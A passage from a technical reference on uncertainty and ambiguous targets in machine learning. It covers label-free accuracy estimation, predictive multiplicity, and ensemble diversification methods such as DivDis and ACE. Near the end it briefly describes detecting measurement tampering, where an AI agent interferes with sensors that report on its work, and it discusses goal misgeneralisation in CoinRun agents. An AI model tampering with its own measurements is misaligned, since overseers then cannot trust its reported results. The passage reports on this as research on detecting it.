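Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that these failures are to some extent unavoidable. Even if you know everything about the labelled training source and everything about the new inputs except their labels, you can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this knowledge, together with your assumptions about the shift, leaves exactly one possible relationship between those inputs and their labels. If two remain possible, some classifier will have a different accuracy under each.

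A simple example is a clinic where half of the patients have flu (the paper uses overlapping bell curves instead). Of the patients with flu, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the others. A classifier that diagnoses flu whenever there is a fever is wrong about 20% of patients. One month, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 75%, and nobody has tested that month's patients for flu yet.

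One explanation is an epidemic, in which flu is more common but causes fever as often as before. For the share of fevers to reach 75%, 75% of the patients must have flu, and the classifier's error rate falls to 15%. Another explanation is that a local nurse has started sending people with high temperatures to the clinic. The chance of flu is then still 75% for a patient with a fever and 12.5% for a patient without one, and the error rate rises to about 22%. The temperatures are the same in both cases, so a method that gives the right error rate for the epidemic must give the wrong one for the referrals.

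So no single method can be right for every kind of shift. Garg et al. estimate accuracy from the share of new inputs on which a network's confidence exceeds a threshold. In their tests, this method made two to four times smaller errors than earlier methods, but they say it must also fail on some shifts.

Other methods replace the calibration condition with different assumptions. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train an ensemble to check an existing classifier. They flag the inputs on which most of the ensemble disagrees with the classifier, give each one a label different from the classifier's, retrain the ensemble with these labels and repeat. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs left unflagged. On iWildCam, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier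 methods. Their guarantee requires the ensemble to be mostly right where the classifier is right, and either right or divided on the classifier's unflagged mistakes. These conditions assume that each input has a correct label. Some researchers instead train a critic to disagree with the classifier as much as possible and derive an upper limit on the classifier's error.

### What happens when the target is ambiguous?

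None of these papers tests its method on an ambiguous target, so the calculation that follows is original to this reference. Suppose that 80% of a large ensemble has learned to classify HappyFaces by expression and 20% by the printed word. On the mixed faces, where the two readings conflict, two random members disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The average member is wrong on 20% of the mixed faces if the principal meant expressions and 80% if the principal meant text, so the estimate of 32% is wrong either way. Over the whole HappyFaces test set, where half the faces are mixed, the estimated error is 16%, while the true error is either 10% or 40%.

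In the proof, an 80 to 20 split among the votes gave the right answer because the correct labels were split the same way, with 80 images of one kind and 20 of the other. Here a single intention applies to every mixed face, so the label that 80% of members choose is correct either every time or never. The ensemble cannot be calibrated under either reading.

The 32% figure is correct only as an average over hypothetical principals. If the target were set by a randomly drawn ensemble member, the expected error would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. But, as in the two-weight model, the split among members need not match the probability that a principal meant expressions.

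The estimate would be correct in one realistic situation, where intention varies between inputs as if by chance. Suppose a different user supplied each mixed face, and 80% of the users wanted the expression. The correct labels would then be split like the votes, and the true average error would be 32%.

Changing the split gives a fuller picture of what the estimate can miss.

| Members that follow the expression | Disagreement on mixed faces | Average error if expressions are meant | Average error if text is meant |
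|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When every member follows the same reading, the estimated error is zero, but the true error may be 100%. With an even split, the estimate is correct whichever reading the principal meant. But the average doesn't show that half of the members are always right about the mixed faces and the other half are always wrong.

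Agreement-on-the-line has the same problem. On mixed faces, a network that is right a fraction x of the time under one target is right 1 − x of the time under the other, and Φ⁻¹(1 − x) = −Φ⁻¹(x). So if accuracy follows a line with slope a and intercept b when expressions are the target, it follows one with slope −a and intercept −b when text is. Agreement does not depend on the target, so there is only one agreement line, and it can match at most one of these accuracy lines unless both are flat at zero. We could not tell which one it matched even if the agreement line were perfectly straight.

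The same reasoning applies to any method that uses only the training data, the networks and unlabelled images. These inputs are the same whether the principal meant expressions or text, so the method must give the same estimate either way, even though the accuracies usually differ. Estimating accuracy without labels therefore requires assuming a single target, and these methods cannot test that assumption.

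Research on calibration relies on the same assumption. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes it explicit by defining its aim as calibration to "one latent binary outcome" behind several imperfect labels. This is reasonable if the labels are doctors' opinions about whether a patient has a disease. But if they come from assistants who label mixed faces by different rules, the method would treat a difference of interpretation as a mistake.

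*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports Baan and colleagues' argument that the usual measure of calibration error is ill-defined when annotators genuinely disagree, because there is no single correct label to compare predictions with. The paper keeps the measure but compares predictions with a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. If 80% of annotators labelled mixed faces by expression, the ensemble in the example would be calibrated in this sense, and 32% would be its true error rate. This restores a single target, but that target is a random annotator's answer. If the principal meant expressions, the average member would still be wrong on 20% of the mixed faces.

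If the principal has one reading in mind, a single reliable label on a mixed face would show whether the error is 20% or 80%, but the method would then require a label. If the principal has never considered a smiling face marked SAD, neither figure is the error rate yet, but the estimate is still 32%.

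## Will more data make the disagreement go away?

When ensemble members disagree, the usual advice is to collect more training data, because the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. Young traces this definition to a much-cited sentence by Kendall and Gal (2017) about uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". Experiments often seem to support it. When Heiss and colleagues gave their ensembles more training examples, estimated epistemic uncertainty clearly fell and estimated aleatoric uncertainty did not. Even so, they decline to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever "more data" reduces.

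*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into four parts. Only two, the variation between training runs and the variation between samples, disappear with unlimited data and ideal training. The third is the error of a model that is too restricted, which remains however much data the model gets. The fourth is doubt about whether the training data are informative about the new inputs. The textbook rule that more data removes epistemic uncertainty is therefore roughly right for inputs that resemble the training data, but it can fail completely for others.

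### Inside the training distribution

If two classifiers have error rates e₁ and e₂ on the same inputs, their disagreement rate is at most e₁ + e₂, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they give an input different labels. Two classifiers that are wrong on 2% and 3% of the training distribution can differ on at most 5% of it, and if more data pushes both error rates towards zero, their disagreement rate there must approach zero too. The two perfect HappyFaces classifiers have error rates that add up to zero on the training distribution but to 100% on the mixed faces, so the bound allows them to disagree about every mixed face.

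*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a limit on how much models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree. If the best classifier has an error rate of R and a competitor's is at most ε higher, the two differ on at most 2R + ε of the data. One example in the paper reaches this limit. It has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square. Two opposite corners are positive, the other two are negative, and each classifier must separate them with one straight line. The best lines get three corners right and one wrong. There are four ways to do this, and any two of the resulting classifiers differ on 50 points, which is the limit of 2 × 25%. More points at the same corners would not reduce the disagreement, but a classifier that could draw a curved boundary would label every point correctly.

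Models with nearly the same accuracy can also disagree often on real data. On COMPAS, a set of court records that researchers use to predict rearrest, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave different predictions for more than 17% of the people.

Noisy labels also weaken the bound, because errors against noisy labels can't fall to zero. Suppose the more common label for every input is correct 60% of the time. The best possible classifier always chooses it and has an error rate of 40%. A classifier that chooses the other label on a share d of the inputs has an error rate of 40% + 0.2d, so one with an error rate of 42% does this on 10% of them. Two such classifiers can differ on 20% of the inputs, although each is within two percentage points of the best possible error rate. If the labels were split evenly, choosing the other label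 wouldn't raise the error rate, so the error rates would place no limit on the disagreement.

The bound is for labels. For numerical predictions, such as probabilities, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use an identity that works even when errors are large. If D is the average squared difference between two models' predictions and MSE is a model's mean squared error, then

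D = 2 × (MSE of the first + MSE of the second − 2 × MSE of their average).

If we treat the labels from two of the straight-line classifiers as predictions of 0 or 1, each classifier has an MSE of 0.25. Their average is correct on the 50 points where they agree and off by one half on the others, so its MSE is 0.125. The formula gives D = 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, which matches the 50% disagreement rate. Disagreement between two models thus measures how much averaging them would reduce the error. If both models are already about as good as any model can be, averaging can't reduce the error much, so they must nearly agree, even if noisy labels give both a high error.

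The same identity gives a practical bound on how much two ensembles disagree. Suppose two developers each take a different set of k models from the same source and combine them by *stacking*, which means fitting a regression that takes their predictions as inputs. The expected squared difference between the two combined predictions is at most four times the reduction in MSE from doubling k. If going from 20 models to 40 lowers the MSE from 0.110 to 0.105, the expected squared difference is at most 0.02.

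Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee accuracy. Eaton and colleagues describe a source in which almost every model is useless and a very rare one is perfect. Until someone draws the perfect model, doubling k improves nothing, and independently built stacks agree but are all wrong. Their guarantees also average over inputs from the training distribution, so they don't limit disagreement about mixed faces.

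### Settling disputes between equally accurate models

Statisticians call the models that perform within a small tolerance of the best one a *Rashomon set*. The size of the set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. Random starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than random data order did, but with more disagreement among the members.

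If two members of the set disagree on a large enough part of the training distribution, labels from that part can show that at least one of them is wrong. Reconcile, a procedure by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, applies this idea to predicted probabilities. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) presents its first implementation.

1. Find the inputs on which model A's probability exceeds model B's by more than a tolerance, and those on which B's exceeds A's. Choose one of these two regions.
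2. Compare each model's average prediction in the region with the share of positive labels there.
3. Shift the predictions of the model that is further off until its average is right.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than the tolerance on only a small share of the data.

Suppose A gives the loan applicants in the region an average repayment probability of 0.70, B gives them 0.40, and 45% of them repay. A is off by 0.25 and B by 0.05. Since the two averages are 0.30 apart, at least one would be off by 0.15 or more whatever the repayment rate. Lowering A's predictions by 0.25 reduces its mean squared error in the region by 0.25², or about 0.06. Every correction reduces one model's mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must end. For a tolerance ε and a permitted share α, it needs at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the models' initial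 mean squared errors. In tests on five datasets, Behzad and colleagues found that the procedure converged quickly and left the models almost identical.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, applied a related method to sets of 25 models. They counted two models as disagreeing when their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The disagreement rate fell by 99.7% on census income data and by 99.8% on COMPAS, while accuracy rose by 0.3% on the census data and fell by 0.7% on COMPAS. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because each correction moves a model towards the average of the set as well as towards the labels. The method also can't find an error that all the models share.

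Another of their techniques, outlier correction, would be risky if the target were in doubt. It flips training labels that the models' average prediction strongly contradicts. If 25 models had all learned to read the words in HappyFaces, and the principal then labeled a few mixed faces by expression, the technique would treat those labels as mistakes and reverse the only evidence of what the principal wanted.

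Disputes about single individuals are harder to settle than disputes about regions. In a test set of 10,000 people, one person contributes at most 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, so two models can be equally accurate and still contradict each other about her. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) exploited this by editing model parameters on four datasets about credit, income and rearrest. With one exception, they could reverse the decision for any chosen person in the validation data while keeping the model's mean squared error within 1% of the reference model's. When they ran Reconcile on manipulated models, it resolved most disagreements, but the result favoured the manipulator more often when the opposing model was also chosen adversarially than when it was chosen at random. The agreement reached can therefore depend on which models are reconciled.

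None of this helps with HappyFaces. The emotion classifier and the text classifier already agree on the training data, where each face's expression matches its text, so Reconcile would stop before making any corrections. It needs labels for mixed faces, where the expression and text conflict and the classifiers disagree, but the training source never supplies any.

### When the training source never reaches the question

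The two-region example from Young, with its hidden bit J, is an extreme case of this situation. All the training examples are of type 0, so any dataset is equally probable whether J is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds at 50 to 50 no matter how many of these examples there are, and the one bit of uncertainty about type 1 labels remains until someone supplies one.

In this example, two standard accounts of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Researchers measure epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the unknown J and the label, which makes the whole bit epistemic. They also define it as the uncertainty that more training data removes, but more data removes none of this bit. Under that definition the bit would have to be aleatoric, and it isn't, because J determines the label.

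Most researchers would probably reply that they only meant reducible in principle, by data of some kind. Young accepts this but points out that reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect. Many working systems still rely on the literal definition. An automated system that responds to an uncertain input by ordering more samples from the usual source would, in this example, spend money on useless data.

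A noisier version of the example shows how to measure each of Young's three classes of uncertainty. Suppose type 1 labels match J only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty about a type 1 label is still 1 bit. Of this, 0.47 bits are aleatoric, because even someone who knew J would have a 10% chance of error. The other 0.53 bits are mechanism-reducible, and the sample-reducible part is zero. One outside type 1 label no longer reveals J for certain, but it lowers the expected epistemic uncertainty from 0.53 bits to 0.21. Two labels lower it to 0.12, and three to 0.06.

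### Can more data make it worse?

Under the conditions of this example, where training data carry no information about J, Young proves that more of them can never lower the epistemic uncertainty and may raise it. The proof uses an exact formula for the value of a new observation Z:

fall in epistemic uncertainty = (information Z gives about J) − (information Z would give about J if the answer were already known).

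Suppose J and the answer are two independent coin flips, and Z is a report of whether they match. On its own, Z carries no information about J, so the first term is 0. Z would reveal J to someone who already knew the answer, so the second term is 1 bit, and the value of Z is −1 bit. Knowing J would not help to guess the answer before the report, but would be enough to work it out afterwards. The total uncertainty about the answer stays at 1 bit, but all of it changes from aleatoric to epistemic.

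The effect is much smaller in Young's simulations of smooth curves. These use two kinds of curve that behave identically within the range of the data, but one kind can vary more outside it. At a point just outside the range, the epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats) as the number of data points grew from 2 to 32. The added points sharpen the predictions for each kind of curve without showing which kind is right, so finding out would provide slightly more information. New data can therefore be informative even when the epistemic score doesn't fall.

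### A small share of the right examples

Real datasets are rarely as clean as this. A collection of matching faces might contain one mixed face in ten thousand because of a printing error. In the noiseless two-region example, a single type 1 example in the training data reveals J. If such examples make up a share η of the source, the chance that n examples include none is (1 − η)ⁿ, which is also the expected remaining uncertainty in bits.

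| Share of type 1 examples | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.37 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The textbook rule is true for every share η above zero, but it may be of no practical use. The effect of more data depends on n × η, the number of relevant examples that the dataset can be expected to contain. If this number is far below 1, more data of the same kind barely reduces epistemic uncertainty. Young proves a similar result for noisy labels. With the 10% noise used above and a share of 1 in 10,000, at least a quarter of the initial epistemic uncertainty is left after 7,800 examples.

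These results describe an ideal reasoner who already knows that type 1 examples are the informative ones, whereas a network has to discover this in training. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that networks can. The networks see images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left one of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The label records whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, high digits are reddish and low ones greenish, so a network can use either shape or colour to do the task.

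Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But they had learned to use colour, and when the experimenters edited one digit so that colour and shape could conflict, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, this figure fell to 3% as the training set grew. One in ten is a large share, though, and the experiment doesn't show how networks would perform with one in ten thousand.

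### Why the ensemble may stop disagreeing anyway

The uncertainty discussed so far is that of an ideal reasoner. An ensemble's mutual-information score only estimates this uncertainty, and the score can fall to nearly zero while the uncertainty itself stays the same.

Suppose a developer trains networks on a long series of labelling jobs. The principal wants labels for the facial expression in half the jobs and for the text in the other half, and nothing in the input shows which. A network that confidently picks one reading will be badly wrong in half the jobs. The best a network can do is give a smiling face marked SAD a probability of 0.5 of being "happy", and with enough training every network in the ensemble will learn to do this. The mutual-information score is then zero, as with the prompt "Who won the race?", and the usual decomposition treats all the uncertainty as chance, even though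 one sentence from the principal would remove it.

Young proves that this happens whenever one prediction is better than all others on average over the jobs and training reliably finds it. In an experiment with the noisy two-region example, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.3681 nats (the 0.53 bits from before) throughout training, but an ensemble of eight small networks scored 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. The first score came from the random starting weights, so it wasn't even a rough measurement of the true value. To get the correct score, half of the members would have to predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, but training penalises both predictions.

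Calibration checks don't reveal the problem. Over many jobs, a smiling face marked SAD is "happy" half the time, so a prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

The theorem applies to models that learn from many tasks, such as those that infer the current task from examples in their input. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset. Where that dataset doesn't determine the predictions, the members keep disagreeing by an amount that depends on their starting weights, as in the two-weight model. In both cases, the score doesn't measure how much is left to learn.

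### A test for the benefit of more data

Young builds a statistical test on the result that training data cannot lower this kind of uncertainty. The hypothesis is that data from the training source carry no information about J. If it is true, the epistemic uncertainty can't be lower with a large dataset than with a small one. The test estimates the uncertainty at two dataset sizes, averaging over many simulated datasets, and rejects the hypothesis if the uncertainty is lower at the larger size by more than a set margin. The margin is wide enough that the test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

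Two control experiments each used datasets of 2 and 24 points, with 8,000 simulated datasets of each size and a margin of 0.021 nats. In one, J affected the curves only outside the range of the data. The estimated uncertainty stayed the same to five decimal places, and the test did not reject the hypothesis in any of ten runs. In the other, J set the variance of the curves everywhere, so the data gradually revealed J. The uncertainty fell by 0.036 nats on average, and the test rejected the hypothesis in all ten runs.

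If uncertainty clearly falls in the test, data from the source help, but if it doesn't fall, more data may still help. With a share of 1 in 10,000 in the table above, increasing the dataset from 10 examples to 100 lowers the expected uncertainty only from 0.999 to 0.990 bits, which is well within the margin of Young's experiments. In another simulation, the uncertainty rose until there were about 12 data points and only then began to fall, so a test that stopped at 12 would have wrongly suggested that more data wouldn't reduce it.

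It also requires a known prior, meaning a complete list of the possible targets with a probability for each. Young's simulations have one because Young specified it. The owner of a HappyFaces classifier doesn't have one, and can't use the ensemble's mutual-information score instead, because longer training can lower that score from 0.231 to 0.00035 without anyone learning anything about J. Whether a weaker test could work without a prior is an open question.

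### Asking the cheapest separating question

If the training source can't settle the disagreement, someone has to choose an observation that can, and Khanzadeh and colleagues give a method for choosing it. They first prove that observation alone isn't enough. Among the candidate models that fit all the data, some pair differs most often after an intervention, such as changing a digit's colour. If that pair differs on 40% of interventions, any answer a learner gives must be wrong on at least 20% under one of the two models, because it can't match both where they differ. More observations of the same kind don't lower this limit.

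Their procedure, *interventional separation selection*, keeps a list of all the candidates that fit the observations. It finds the least resource-intensive intervention on which two of them disagree, carries it out on the real system, and removes every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within a set resource limit would separate the remaining candidates. If the true system was on the original list, the remaining candidates all agree with it on every intervention within that limit.

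In HappyFaces, the real system is the principal, and an intervention consists of showing the principal a new image to label. Suppose there are four candidate rules.

| Rule for answering "happy" | Smile with SAD | Glum face with HAPPY |
|---|---|---|
| The face smiles | happy | sad |
| The word is HAPPY | sad | happy |
| Both | sad | sad |
| Either | happy | happy |

All four fit the training data perfectly. Labeling a smiling face marked SAD rules out two of them, and labeling a glum face marked HAPPY separates the other two. No method can guarantee to identify the right one with fewer than two yes-or-no answers, because one answer can't distinguish four possibilities.

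Khanzadeh and his co-authors used the procedure to find out what 18 networks had learned in the coloured-digit task. Here the real system was a network, and the candidates were descriptions of what it reads. With a moderate limit on the size of the edits, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total cost of 4.0. The total cost was 5.3 when it chose at random among the edits that separated two candidates, and 33.9 when it chose at random among all edits. For the 96% of images where the correct description was among the candidates, the team checked every permitted edit and found all of the procedure's conclusions were right.

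The procedure's weak point is its list of candidate descriptions, which can all share the same error. In three of the networks, the router that chooses between the left and right digits ignored an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Because the candidates agreed about that unit, the procedure did not test it. When the team allowed larger edits and direct changes to the unit, 97% of runs ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen checks exposed 69% of these. Something similar could happen with HappyFaces if the principal cares only about sincere smiles. None of the four rules distinguishes a sincere smile from a posed one, so they never disagree about the difference, and the procedure would never query the principal about it.

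### From an unidentified target to several valid ones

Suppose a developer proves that the uncertainty about mixed faces will stay at one bit however many matching faces the training source supplies. This shows that the source does not identify the target, but not that the target is ambiguous, with both readings acceptable. In Young's example, J is fixed at either 0 or 1 before the first training example arrives, so one of the two possible predictions is wrong. The uncertainty persists because the data come from a source that cannot reveal J's value.

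The uncertainty persists whether J stands for a fact about people's moods or for a reading that the principal already had in mind. It would also persist if the principal had never chosen between the readings, but we can't use the theorem to detect this, because it assumes that J has a value. Even if the data can't determine J, concluding that more than one answer is acceptable requires a further argument about what makes a target valid.

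New labels don't show whether the principal had a definite rule in mind either. If the principal labels two mixed faces and only one of the four rules fits the labels, the principal may have had that rule in mind all along or may have made it up on seeing the first face. If the principal labels the same face "happy" on Monday and "sad" on Tuesday, none of the candidate rules fits both labels. That could mean the principal hasn't decided, but a careless mistake or a definite rule that depends on something the candidates leave out would have the same result.

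## What does disagreement show when models are trained to disagree?

A developer needs at least two candidate rules to ask the principal a separating question, but an ordinary ensemble may supply only one. If every network has learned to read the words in HappyFaces, the ensemble gives the developer no reason to ask what the principal meant. Researchers have therefore designed methods that train models to disagree. These methods find rules that ordinary ensembles miss, but the resulting disagreement is harder to interpret because training encourages it.

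### When every member learns the same rule

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for touching a coin. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and then moved it. The agents tended to ignore the coin and keep running right. Getting the coin and getting to the right had earned the same rewards in training, and the agents had learned the second goal, a failure researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

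Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but probably picked up most of its coins by accident, since a script that kept moving right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.5%. In one level the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it. An ensemble of such agents would agree about where to go.

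The same thing happens with image classifiers. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed the exceptions from the Waterbirds training images, leaving only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. They then trained an ordinary ensemble of two networks, which had an accuracy of 34.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. That is worse than guessing. Using a few labels to pick the better network raised the accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither network had learned to classify the birds properly.

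Ensemble members can also all rely on the same mix of features. In a toy task where any one of three inputs was enough to predict the label, independently trained networks all used the three inputs about equally, so none learned a rule based on one input alone.

### Training heads to be independent

The method that Lee, Yao and Finn propose is called DivDis. It uses one network with a shared body and two or more output layers, called *heads*, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Besides the labelled training images, it needs unlabelled images of the kind that the classifier will meet in use. In HappyFaces, these are the unlabelled images that include mixed faces. Training minimises the sum

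fit + λ₁ × dependence + λ₂ × imbalance,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

The fit term is each head's ordinary training loss on the labelled images. The dependence term is the mutual information between two heads' labels across all the unlabelled images, or how much you learn about one head's label from seeing the other's. This differs from the mutual-information score used so far, which compares the members' probabilities on a single input. The imbalance term measures how far each head's proportions of "happy" and "sad" are from those the developer expects.

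Suppose that the four combinations of face and word are equally common among the unlabelled images and that the first head has learned expressions. The table gives the dependence term for four possible second heads.

| What the second head does on the unlabelled images | Dependence |
|---|---|
| Labels by expression | 1 bit |
| Gives the opposite of the expression | 1 bit |
| Labels by the printed word | 0 bits |
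| Always answers "happy" | 0 bits |

The loss therefore favours a text classifier over a copy of the first head. It also discourages a head that reverses the first one's predictions, because such a head would disagree on every image while using the same feature. A head that always predicts "happy" is independent of any other head, so the loss includes the imbalance term to exclude it.

A developer must then choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. On the altered Waterbirds images, the chosen head reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. In another test, where each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, one label was enough to identify the better head.

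DivDis works best when the candidate rules are independent on the unlabelled images. If only 10% of the HappyFaces images were mixed, expression and word would match 90% of the time, and the correct pair of classifiers would have a dependence of 0.53 bits. The heads could lower this dependence by also disagreeing about faces where expression and word match, even though both readings give those faces the same label. A concurrent method, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), has the opposite problem because it rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image. It aims to spread an ensemble over all the functions that fit the training data, so that one member is close to the right function.

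Both methods depend on their unlabelled images. If none of these images contain mixed faces, the two readings never conflict on them, and nothing pushes the heads towards one reading each. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a variant that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set.

### Disagreeing on only some of the images

The *mix rate* is the share of new inputs on which the candidate rules conflict. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, ACE, that needs only a lower bound on this rate. With two heads and a lower bound of 10%, ACE works as follows.

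1. Train both heads to fit the labelled images.
2. For each unlabelled image, calculate the probability that head 1 answers "happy" and head 2 "sad", and the probability of the reverse. If the heads give "happy" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the first kind of split has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
3. Pick the images with the highest probability for each kind of split. Among 1,000 images, a 10% bound gives 50 for each kind.
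4. Train the heads to make those splits more confidently, and ignore the other unlabelled images.
5. Repeat with the updated heads. (In practice ACE does this on small batches, and the bound rises gradually from zero.)

ACE thus amplifies small differences that already exist between the heads. Daniels and his co-authors prove that the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible loss as long as the bounds don't exceed the true rates. The same is true for DivDis at only one mix rate (50% if "happy" and "sad" are equally common under both rules), and for *Agree to Disagree* only at 100%. The proof doesn't show that other pairs have a higher loss. As the paper points out, the correct pair also achieves the lowest possible loss in ordinary training, because it fits the labelled data perfectly.

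The main experiments used six datasets in which two features matched perfectly in training: a toy set of points, two sets of joined pictures, altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, and a set of sentence pairs. The team varied the mix rate from 10% to 100% and compared ACE with DivDis, *Agree to Disagree* and ordinary training. With a bound of 10%, ACE was the best method when the true mix rate was also 10%. With a bound of 50%, it was the best at mix rates of 50% and above but did badly below that.

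The next table comes from the original Waterbirds images. Bird and background conflict in some of the training images and in about half of the new images.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| *Agree to Disagree* | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
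| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in learning the second rule, the background, but it has this advantage only with the right bound. Its lead over DivDis in worst-group accuracy is within the variation between runs. The DivDis paper also reports 81.0% on that measure, though it used labelled images of the new kind to tune the method's settings. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to choose which head to count as the bird classifier, so their scores don't reflect the difficulty of making that choice without them.

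HappyFaces isn't among these datasets. Its developers had earlier reported a score of 92.5% with their own method, apparently a forerunner of ACE, when 10% of the unlabelled images were mixed. The score is the average accuracy of the expression classifier and the text classifier, so two heads that both classified the text would get 75%.

The team also applied ACE to *measurement tampering*, where an AI agent may interfere with the sensors that report on its work. The labelled examples all have measurements that haven't been tampered with, and the task is to tell real successes from faked ones. ACE came within one point of the best existing detector on one of two datasets and was further behind on the other.

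Daniels and colleagues report two main limitations. The results depend heavily on the lower bound, which they choose in a partly ad hoc way. The heads may also learn to disagree based on an irrelevant feature while still fitting the labelled data.

### A human chooses between two goals

Armstrong and his co-authors had applied an earlier version of ACE to CoinRun. Their agent played the first 50 steps of 50 new levels without rewards. ACE compared the observations from these levels with those from the training levels and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at one high-scoring image for each and pick the intended goal.

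After 100,000 further training steps with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. A third agent, which pursued the average of the two rewards without asking anyone, got it in 65.4%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standard agent never trained on levels with a moved coin. The paper also doesn't report how much the results varied across training runs.

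The human's choice settled what the goal was, but even with the correct reward function, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. If this agent had been part of an ensemble, some disagreement would have remained after the human had fully explained the goal.

### Reweighting many heads

A person can't easily choose among a hundred classifiers, so Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and use a few labelled examples to weight them. Head k gets a weight proportional to exp(−Lₖ), where Lₖ is the number of mistakes it makes on those examples.

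Suppose that 80 of 100 heads read the words in HappyFaces, 20 recognise expressions, and the principal labels mixed faces by expression. Each label multiplies the weight of the heads that read words by 1/e, or about 0.37, relative to the others. The expression heads' share of the total weight rises from 20% to 40% after one label, 65% after two and 97% after five. The initial split is weak evidence of what the principal meant, and it soon has little effect on the weights.

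In this method, each head adds its output to that of a fixed random network, which usually keeps the heads different. Training does not directly reward disagreement, however, and nothing guarantees that the heads will stay different. If they all learn the same function, no weighting of the heads can change the answer.

The main tests of the method used *reward models*, networks that score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them. One reward model picked the better of two responses 88.4% of the time. The plain average of 100 heads built on it scored 87.1%. Reweighting the heads with one example per type of task gave 86.5%, five examples gave 88.5%, and ten gave 89.7%. Weights chosen using the test answers reached 93.1%, so the heads differed in useful ways that ten examples only partly captured.

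Reweighting did not help on four other datasets, of online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that reweighting works when people want different things and fails when the inputs have changed. If so, a developer could use it as a rough test for ambiguity. But in their own results, reweighting also lowered the error on unusual inputs from 0.166 to 0.157 on a dataset about energy efficiency, where the correct answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. A failure is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that no head had learned the right function.

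### The same operation as an error bound

A different group of researchers trains models to disagree in order to find out how wrong a classifier might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take a finished classifier and train a second one, the *critic*, to agree with it on the training inputs and contradict it on the new ones. The *disagreement discrepancy* is

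(disagreement rate on new inputs) − (disagreement rate on training inputs).

If the critic always gave the correct labels, each disagreement would be a mistake by the classifier. The discrepancy would then be exactly the increase in the classifier's error rate between the training inputs and the new inputs. Nobody knows the correct labels for the new inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as theirs would be. It follows that

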